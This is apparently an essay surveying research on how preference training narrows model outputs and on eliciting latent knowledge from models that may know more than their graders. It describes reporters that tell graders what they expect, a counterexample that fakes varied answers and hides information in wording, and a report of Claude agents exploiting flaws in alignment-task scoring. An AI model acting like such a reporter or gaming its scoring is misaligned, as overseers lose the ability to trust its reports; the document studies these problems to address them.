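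Most of this gain came from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. The table shows averages over 40 questions of this kind and several models.

| Prompt | Share of valid answers given | Share of given answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
| A list | 64% | 96% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 96% |

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to list every valid answer they could and found even better coverage. On 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, the best single model covered 96.9 percent, and a model picked at random for each question covered 92.7 percent.

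On open-ended requests, the best model scored only 23.8 percent on a measure that combines the number of distinct answers with their quality. The best model gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, so the low score doesn't mean that the models couldn't produce different answers. The quality scores came from one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested, so its preferences may have affected the result.

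These experiments recovered common knowledge. Language models can name Wyoming, and a user who gets "California" can easily ask for more states. But a reply about how to sleep better can look complete without mentioning morning light. A user who has never heard that morning light can improve sleep won't think to ask about it, so leaving it out has much the same effect on them as if the model didn't know it.

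### Does lost variety mean lost facts?

Much of the evidence for narrowing comes from jokes, poems and stories, where losing an output doesn't mean losing a true claim. When a question has one right answer, losing variety can even help, because it may remove wrong answers.

Results from Zhang and colleagues support this objection. They tested several models on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA. With an ordinary prompt, the first answer was right 31.0 percent of the time, and at least one of five answers was right for 43.0 percent of questions. Verbalized sampling raised these figures to only 32.9 and 44.8 percent. Asking the models to think step by step, without asking for probabilities, raised the share of questions with at least one right answer to 47.3 percent. If the models had been giving typical wrong answers in place of many right ones, verbalized sampling should have uncovered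 more of the right ones, since it restored so much variety elsewhere. However, the test did not include the models' base versions, so it can't rule out that training had made some facts harder to reach by any prompt.

Narrowing extends to factual questions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports earlier research on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions. The percentage alone doesn't show whether those shared answers were true or repeated the misconception.

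Researchers also disagree about how severe the narrowing is. Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The answers were again concentrated, with the river appearing in 80.5 percent of them, but the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers.

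Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity score behind the broader claim. Jiang and colleagues had treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Pairs from the original study still did so two to three times as often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models' output varies more than the human text it should match.

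But the objection is weaker for questions with many right answers. "Wyoming" is as correct as "California", so a model that nearly always says "California" is leaving out true answers, not just unusual styles. Similarly, a reply about sleep can't fit all the correct advice, so typicality bias can determine whether it includes Fact D or something equally correct. SimpleQA can't detect this loss because each of its questions has only one right answer.

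The same bias also makes the invented herbal remedy rarer, if it is as unfamiliar as morning light and raters can't tell which of the two works. Whether that trade-off improves the advice depends on how many of the unusual claims that raters pass over are true, and nobody in these studies counted the true ones.

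## Is the narrowing caused by agreement or by reinforcement learning itself?

A model's answers could become more conventional without any reward for agreement. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards whatever scores best, so even an accurate reward might make unusual truths rarer. In that case, better references and better-informed raters would not fully solve the problem.

### A reward that represents the raters exactly

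Suppose a model can suggest coffee or tea, and 60 percent of raters prefer coffee. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out what happens when the reward represents such a split perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards differ by log(60/40). The optimum with a drift penalty is then

odds of coffee after training = odds before training × (60/40)^(1/β)

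If the model starts at 50/50 and β is 1, it ends at 60/40, just like the raters. With β = 0.1, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model suggests coffee 98 percent of the time and tea 2 percent. With no penalty, it always suggests coffee, and would even if the raters had split 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when training nearly eliminates a minority preference.

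The result also depends on the starting model. Even with β = 1, a model that suggests coffee 10 percent of the time before training does so only 14 percent of the time afterward. In the experiments, the starting models usually gave one of two replies a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the replies differed in length.

None of this requires a mistake by the raters or the reward model. But when the question is factual, what raters know decides which answer gains. Suppose 20 percent of raters know that morning light improves sleep (fact D) and prefer the reply that mentions it, while the rest don't know this and prefer the reply without it. The raters' ignorance creates a four-to-one preference for the reply without fact D. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β = 0.1, optimization turns that preference into odds of about a million to one against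 the reply with fact D.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is a *matching regularizer*. It replaces the drift penalty with a bonus of −log(probability), which is larger for rarer answers. At the optimum, reward plus bonus must be equal for every answer, because otherwise the model could gain by shifting probability from one to another. For coffee and tea, this means

reward for coffee − log(probability of coffee) = reward for tea − log(probability of tea)

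Since the rewards differ by log(60/40), the probabilities must be 60 and 40 percent, whatever the starting model preferred.

The bonus also favors gibberish, because most possible strings of words are very improbable. A small model trained this way stopped writing readable text. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers with a high enough probability under the starting model, and kept the ordinary drift penalty for the others. Their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. But an obscure truth, like gibberish, doesn't get the bonus if its probability under the starting model is very low.

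The method is intended for questions without a single correct answer. If 60 percent of raters thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, a model that matched them perfectly would make that mistake 60 percent of the time. That is better than making it 98 percent of the time, but a reward based on the correct answer would favor Harrisburg.

### What a gold reward does to a rare right answer

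Suppose a question has two right answers, and the model gives one 60 percent of the time and the other 0.5 percent of the time. The table shows the optimum with β = 0.1 under a gold reward that accepts both answers and under an answer key that lists only the common one.

| Answer | Before training | Gold reward | Incomplete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and right | 60% | 99.2% | 99.997% |
| Rare and right | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.00004% |
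| Wrong | 39.5% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

At this ideal optimum, the gold reward makes the rare right answer slightly more common, and only the incomplete key suppresses it. The common right answer is still 120 times as likely as the rare one.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a drift penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum itself tends to concentrate probability on few answers. Both conclusions fit the table, since an answer with a probability of 0.00004 percent is still possible but would rarely appear. GX-Chen and colleagues propose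 changing the training objective so that its optimum includes several different good answers.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing the usual drift penalty causes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, and they attribute this to the common form of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing it with other measures of drift from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias inherited from the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the narrowing to the basic goal of maximizing average reward, which would make a weak penalty or too little exploration only part of the explanation.

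### Right answers that the checker seldom sees

Real training differs from the ideal optimum because the checker can only grade answers that the model writes. If the model gives an answer 0.5 percent of the time, that answer has about an 8 percent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁶) of appearing at least once in a group of 16. In the other 92 percent of groups, even a perfect checker cannot reward it. If those groups contain the common right answer, training makes that answer more likely, which can make the rare one less likely.

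In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied this problem in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 problems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained model solved more problems than the original when given up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given several hundred.

The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

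1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. If p is 1 in 512, the chance of solving the problem in 512 attempts is 63 percent. Raising p by a fifth increases this to 70 percent, although success on a single attempt improves by only 0.04 percentage points. Success over many attempts therefore depends on making rare correct proofs more likely.

He and colleagues tested whether GRPO did this by ranking each group's correct proofs by their original probability. Training usually made the most common proofs more likely, but almost never the rarest. The GRPO objective doesn't favor common proofs, so the researchers suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model. They saw the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a very small network.

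Their correction reduces the reward for common correct proofs:

reward = correctness × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

Here G is the number of attempts, and rank is 0 for the most probable attempt. With 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it was the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it was the least probable, while a wrong proof still gets nothing.

They also tried updating the model more than once on each batch. GRPO limits how far an answer's probability can rise per batch, so once the common proofs reach the limit, further updates mostly affect the rare ones. The table shows how many problems each version solved during one pass through the training set.

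| Training | Problems solved out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Lower reward for common proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger drift penalty. That penalty alone stopped the decline in success when the model had many attempts, but it improved little on the original model. Lowering the reward for common proofs slightly reduced success when the model had only one or two attempts.

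This is good evidence that training can neglect rare correct answers even without a reward for agreement. But the rare proofs were mostly unusual ways to prove a theorem stated in the problem, not unusual facts. The correction also depends on a checker that marks rare answers as correct. Because the correction multiplies the original reward, a true claim that scores zero because it is missing from the answer key still scores zero.

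Another remedy is to train only by penalizing wrong answers. *CoRPO* (2025) cites research in which this improved success whether the model had few or many attempts, while training only by rewarding right answers reduced variety. The remedy has a similar limit, because it would also penalize correct answers missing from an incomplete answer key.

Making a model's output more random doesn't reliably recover valid answers it rarely gives. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the next-word probabilities of 14 models and found many valid but rare continuations ranked among invalid ones, so more randomness brings out both. A checker can separate the two in a proof, but someone asking about sleep might get a made-up herbal remedy as often as the advice about morning light.

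### Where variety disappears

Much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 published versions of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

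| Model | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The demonstrations for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from more varied sources. Think had already lost most of its variety before preference training began. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off Think's step-by-step reasoning, its answers became less accurate but no more varied.

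The last row suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much. But those models solved only 50 to 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model, so the training may have had too little effect to narrow their answers. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage for Instruct removed 37 percent of the base model's variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct outputs, 57 to 64 percent of the drop in variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10 percent on one set of programming tasks. The correct outputs differed mostly in how they reached or wrote a solution, not in the facts they contained.

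Other studies differ on which training stage causes the narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on more demonstrations made its stories less varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after the models were trained to follow instructions, the larger ones wrote less varied stories in most comparisons.

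Demonstrations don't always have this effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, three of four models initially repeated the same survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Training on enough real survey responses brought all four close to the human level. So training on demonstrations seems to move a model towards the variety they contain, which can be low if they come from two similar models.

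#### The 40 to 79 percent figure

*The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026) reported the earlier finding that for 40 to 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions, a model's answers all had the same meaning. Liu had an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B answer 790 of these questions about common misconceptions, ten times each. The two percentages are different measurements of the same answers, not a range across models.

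The 40 percent figure is the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group when Liu linked answers that shared enough pairs of letters, so it isn't a direct measure of meaning. The 79 percent figure comes from a model that scores similarity of meaning, and it would have been 60 percent with a slightly stricter cutoff or 92 percent with a slightly looser one. On 200 of the questions, the letter-pair method put all ten answers in one group 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for a stricter test of whether the answers implied one another.

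Liu also limited the answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the letter-pair figure from 32 to 8 percent, though Liu's abstract reports 33.5 percent at that length on 200 questions. Other models narrowed much less. The figure was 5.5 percent for a small Llama model and 1.0 percent for a Mistral model. The Qwen base model's figure was also 1.0 percent.

Liu blames the narrowing on preference training more than on demonstrations, but the evidence is mixed. In one family of models, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 0 to 1.5 percent after training on demonstrations, and to 4.0 percent after preference training. But the average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In another family, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after training on demonstrations,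 then rose to 9.31 after preference training and reinforcement learning.

All the answers in a group can also be correct. For example, all ten answers to a question about eating watermelon seeds said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

### Changing only the reward

Researchers could separate the effect of agreement from that of optimization by training copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same optimizer, group size, drift penalty and number of steps. One copy would get a gold reward for any true and relevant claim. Another would get a consensus-based reward from references that omit some of those claims. A third, trained on random rewards, would help show how much the training procedure narrows answers on its own.

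Before training, the researchers would sample many answers and have experts identify true claims that the model rarely makes. After training, they would count how often each copy made those claims and how often it made rare false ones. They would also ask each copy directly whether the true claims were true, to see whether it denied them or only left them out of its answers.

Suppose a true claim appears in 2 percent of answers before training, 1 percent after training on the gold reward and 0.2 percent after training on the consensus-based reward. The drop to 1 percent occurs even with an accurate reward, so agreement can't explain it. The further drop to 0.2 percent is the effect of agreement. In 1,000 answers, the claim would appear only about ten times with the gold reward and twice with the consensus-based reward, so the comparison would need many claims.

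It would also need long runs, because short ones could make the gold reward and the incomplete key look much the same. In the earlier example, where a rare right answer appears 0.5 percent of the time, the two rewards give identical scores in 92 percent of groups of 16. They differ only when the rare answer appears, which the gold reward favors and the key penalizes.

Experiments with a majority-vote reward need an extra control because a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes excluding the words of the final answer from the training update, so that the model has to improve through its reasoning, and proves under simplifying assumptions that this prevents complete collapse. A training run with this change would help distinguish complete collapse from the loss of particular minority answers.

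Several studies carry out part of this comparison.

| Study | What differed between runs | What the researchers measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Training method, with a perfect checker throughout | Whether rare correct proofs became more likely | A consensus-based reward |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Reward and subject matter together | Variety of meaning | The same prompts for each reward, and a count of rare truths |
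| Wilson and colleagues | Gold or majority-vote reward | Accuracy | Questions with several true answers |
| Shen and colleagues | Gold or majority-vote reward, with and without a checker | Whether any of 32 attempts was right | Questions with several true answers |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Grounding or rubric reward | Number of claims and their support | A gold reward, and a count of true claims missing from the rubric |

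Shen and colleagues' result is the strongest sign that agreement adds to the loss. Their Llama model found a right answer to far fewer problems after training on votes than after training on a gold reward. But the gold reward also exposed the model to the answers, so the gap includes both what the model learned from that exposure and the right answers it lost through voting.

TruthfulQA contains questions that would suit a small version of the missing experiment. When Liu asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, some answers gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and others gave the historical warning, "The Regulars are coming out". A gold reward would reinforce the historical version, while a majority-vote reward would reinforce whichever version the model gave more often. On questions where the false answer starts out more common, comparing the two rewards would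 show how often agreement removes a true answer that the model could already give.

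## What happens when the model knows more than its graders

Developers can give a gold reward for the Paul Revere question because historians can work out what Revere said. When only the model can work out the answer, nobody can supply such a reward. Developers can still train the model on human answers to easier questions and hope that it stays accurate on harder ones. But this training could produce either a model that reports what it has worked out or one that predicts what a person would say.

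### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A camera watches the diamond, and an AI system controls the vault's defenses. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses a sequence that leads to a picture people like, such as the diamond safe on its pedestal. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow.

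A sequence of actions could also tamper with the camera so it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. This information is *latent*, meaning that the people asking the questions can't observe it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report such information.

The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond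 is still there.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases, so scoring them on those labels doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ only in the third case, where people most need the truth.

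Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people label 990 of 1,000 training cases correctly, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Correcting the labels removes this advantage but doesn't give the direct translator one. Like a human simulator, a model that perfectly imitates less knowledgeable people leaves its extra knowledge unused, but a human simulator can emerge even when every label is true.

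### Why rewarding varied answers doesn't help

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos and actions look the same to a person, but a direct translator's answers also depend on what happened out of sight. Developers could therefore reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

This was one of the main ideas in a contest that drew 197 proposals in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats it. Suppose a person who sees a diamond on the video thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the picture is fake. The reporter can use arbitrary details of the predictor's state as random numbers and, in 5 percent of such cases, answer that the diamond is gone. Its answers now vary, and a person would find each of them plausible, but they are unrelated to which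 diamonds are really gone.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with a task, because true answers should be more useful than random ones. But the reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of wording while still telling people what they expect to hear. The Center awarded 32 prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published. Its summary gives a further counterexample for each main family of proposals.

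### What the 2026 theorem rules out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) put the problem in mathematical form using *causal influence diagrams*, networks of arrows that show how facts about the world, a model's decisions and its reward affect one another. In one example, a model reads a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The model can infer the answer because sunshine affects those measurements. But the developers don't measure sunshine itself, so there can be no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

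The diagrams also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable. A soccer referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. For such a model, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, provided that someone can tell which answers are true.

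Friedl and colleagues' next result covers graders who make *learnable* mistakes, meaning that the model's best guess about the grader's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Any model that earns the highest possible reward in training will then answer as the grader would. They call such a model an *evaluation simulator*, since the grader need not be human.

Occasional random mistakes don't have to lead to this, because a true answer still earns more on average than a false one.

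The main theorem applies even if the grader makes no mistakes in training. Suppose that:

- the grader would make mistakes in some situation that the training doesn't include;
- the training method could just as well produce any model that earns the highest possible reward in training.

The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the grader would accept. Both earn full reward in every training situation, so the feedback can't determine which one the model learns. For example, a software engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty. A model trained on those labels may learn to detect faults in general or only those the engineer would notice. The difference appears only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

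The theorem therefore rules out certainty from feedback on behavior alone, even when the feedback is perfect. It doesn't show how likely dishonest models are. It also doesn't rule out training methods that favor honest models for some other reason, such as simplicity, or methods that examine a model's internal computations. Friedl and colleagues suggest further work on the latter.

The argument is also very general, since the paper first proves a version for any two goals that training can't distinguish. The theorem is therefore more a precise statement of how little finite feedback can guarantee than a discovery about language models. It assumes that developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for a model that has developed concepts people lack.

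For unusual truths, these results matter mainly where graders believe something false, and less where a reference merely leaves a fact out.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Researchers can't yet test what happens when people supervise models that surpass them in everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, in which a small model supervised a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

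performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the copy trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60 percent of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

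The students were base models from the GPT-4 family. They beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions |
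| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on text without labels |

Reinforcing the student's confidence had the largest effect. It raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It sometimes made results worse, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size.

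The language results are evidence against the strongest fears about suppression. The supervisor's wrong labels trained the student to give false answers, but the student often gave true ones anyway. However, the results were weakest on the data closest to ordinary chatbot training, in which models learn what raters prefer.

#### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 85 percent. The student must then repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15 percent of the questions, because they can agree on a correct answer on at most 70 percent.

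More training could make this worse. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference data often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen every example once. Using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and 15 on the language questions. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain training would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. A student's advantage over its supervisor therefore depends partly on not fitting the supervisor's labels too closely.

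Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic. A large model may not represent a small model's mistakes well, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior very well. The students had also been trained on text by people who could do these tasks, while superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text and could be harder to bring out.

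#### What later studies found

Later studies found similar limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, large gaps between supervisor and student hurt mainly on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern for image recognition, where the recovered share fell steadily as the supervisor fell further behind. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident but wrong labels do the most damage when new data differ from the training data. A mathematical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor needs to be good and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

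Researchers still debate why students surpass their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student has more capacity, its training favors simpler solutions, or training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a supervisor is, because students inherit only some kinds of error.

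*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that existing work generally assumes clean data, whereas real supervisors and data often have systematic biases. This is a serious gap for studying unusual truths, because a shared preference for familiar answers is one such bias.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a project to improve weak-to-strong training on a pair of small Qwen models. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in seven days. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. But in a technical report, Anthropic says the agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

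### Facts that models encode but rarely state

A student can surpass its supervisor only if it already has the relevant knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much factual knowledge a model contains but doesn't express. They tested chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions. Each had one right answer and asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author.

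For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and scored the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. They ranked answers in three ways. The first used how likely the model was to write each answer. The second asked the model whether the answer was true and used the probability that it said yes. The third used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

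One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a 76 percent probability and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote the listed answer, "Volvo Buses". Including that answer, two candidates were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, asking whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

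On average, the probe found 40 percent more knowledge than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Under a stricter definition, the figure was 7.2 percent. That definition excluded questions on which any sampled answer was right and required the listed answer to have a probability below 1 percent.

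Luck may explain some of these cases, since a random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones, as in the Volvo example, would put the right one first a fifth of the time. But it doesn't explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for every model and every kind of question. The probe learned from the models' own first choices to recognize right answers. If it had only learned to favor likely answers, it would have done badly on right answers the models never gave.

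Hidden knowledge isn't necessarily knowledge that training has suppressed. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test the base models, so the gap may have existed before any training on demonstrations or rewards. Reinforcement learning would also have trouble closing the gap, because even a gold reward can't reinforce an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers also used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers. Average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, and would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Examining a model's internal computations can therefore recover some facts that its answers leave out, but the probe had to be trained on questions with known answers.

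### Labels without human judges

Another approach avoids human judgments during labeling. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label its own training examples by a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

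Here α is a weight. To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, computes the model's probability for that label given all the others, and sums the logarithms of these probabilities. The score is high if the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as whether a solution is mathematically correct. But labeling every example "true" would also be predictable, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as calling reply A better than B and also B better than A.

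The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then labels one example at a time. It can revise earlier labels, so bad initial labels needn't ruin the result. Wen and colleagues trained the model on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained on other labels.

| Task | Other labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
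|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's judgment per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The blog task is the best example of a model surpassing its graders, because people were right only 60 percent of the time. The result on misconceptions matters more for unusual truths, because a method that looked only for agreement among the model's own labels nearly always chose the true answer over the popular mistake. However, the questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions that many writers have already corrected. The last row is weaker evidence, since the test labels were the majority opinion of four people.

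Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored the results, and its scores don't establish whether the assistant's answers were true.

The method still rewards consensus, because it selects labels that agree with one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work, in which coherence is a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the base model learned from its training text. But if that text mostly repeats a mistake, the mistake could be the more coherent answer.

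The method can also produce labels based on the wrong idea. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this arbitrary preference, and its labels were no better than random guesses.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They built datasets where some other feature stood out more than truth, where one label was much more common, or where some questions had no well-defined answer. They tried a range of methods, including training on easy questions in the hope that the model would answer hard ones accurately. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

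### Is the truth easier to learn than human error?

Optimists argue that training will usually favor the direct translator. A human simulator needs a model of the world and a model of how people misunderstand it, while a direct translator needs only the world model and a way to put it into words. If training favors simpler solutions, it should favor the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues wrote that direct translation may be the "most natural" way for a reporter to answer.

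Another version of the argument relies on *salience*, or how prominently a model represents an idea. A base model was trained on vast amounts of text in which being right matters, so it may already have a strong representation of truth. A few imperfect labels could then be enough to direct the model to that representation. This would explain why larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and why coherent labels on TruthfulQA were usually true.

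Neither version is conclusive. Translation may be complicated if a model represents the world very differently from people. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, with nothing that corresponds directly to "the diamond is in the vault". By contrast, a language model learns from the start to predict what people say, so much of a human simulator may already exist before any reward training.

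The kind of error also matters. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students surpassed their supervisors by more when the supervisors' mistakes were harder to imitate. A preference for familiar claims may be easier to imitate than a weak model's scattered mistakes, because it is a simple rule and a language model already computes how predictable any text is. The favorable results are therefore least reassuring for the kind of bias that would suppress unusual truths.

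### Who should judge what is true

If models don't reliably generalize to the truth on their own, the choice of judge matters more. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) consider how institutions could hold AI systems to a standard of truth when accepted opinion may be wrong. They propose penalizing *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. Developers could use the same judgments in training.

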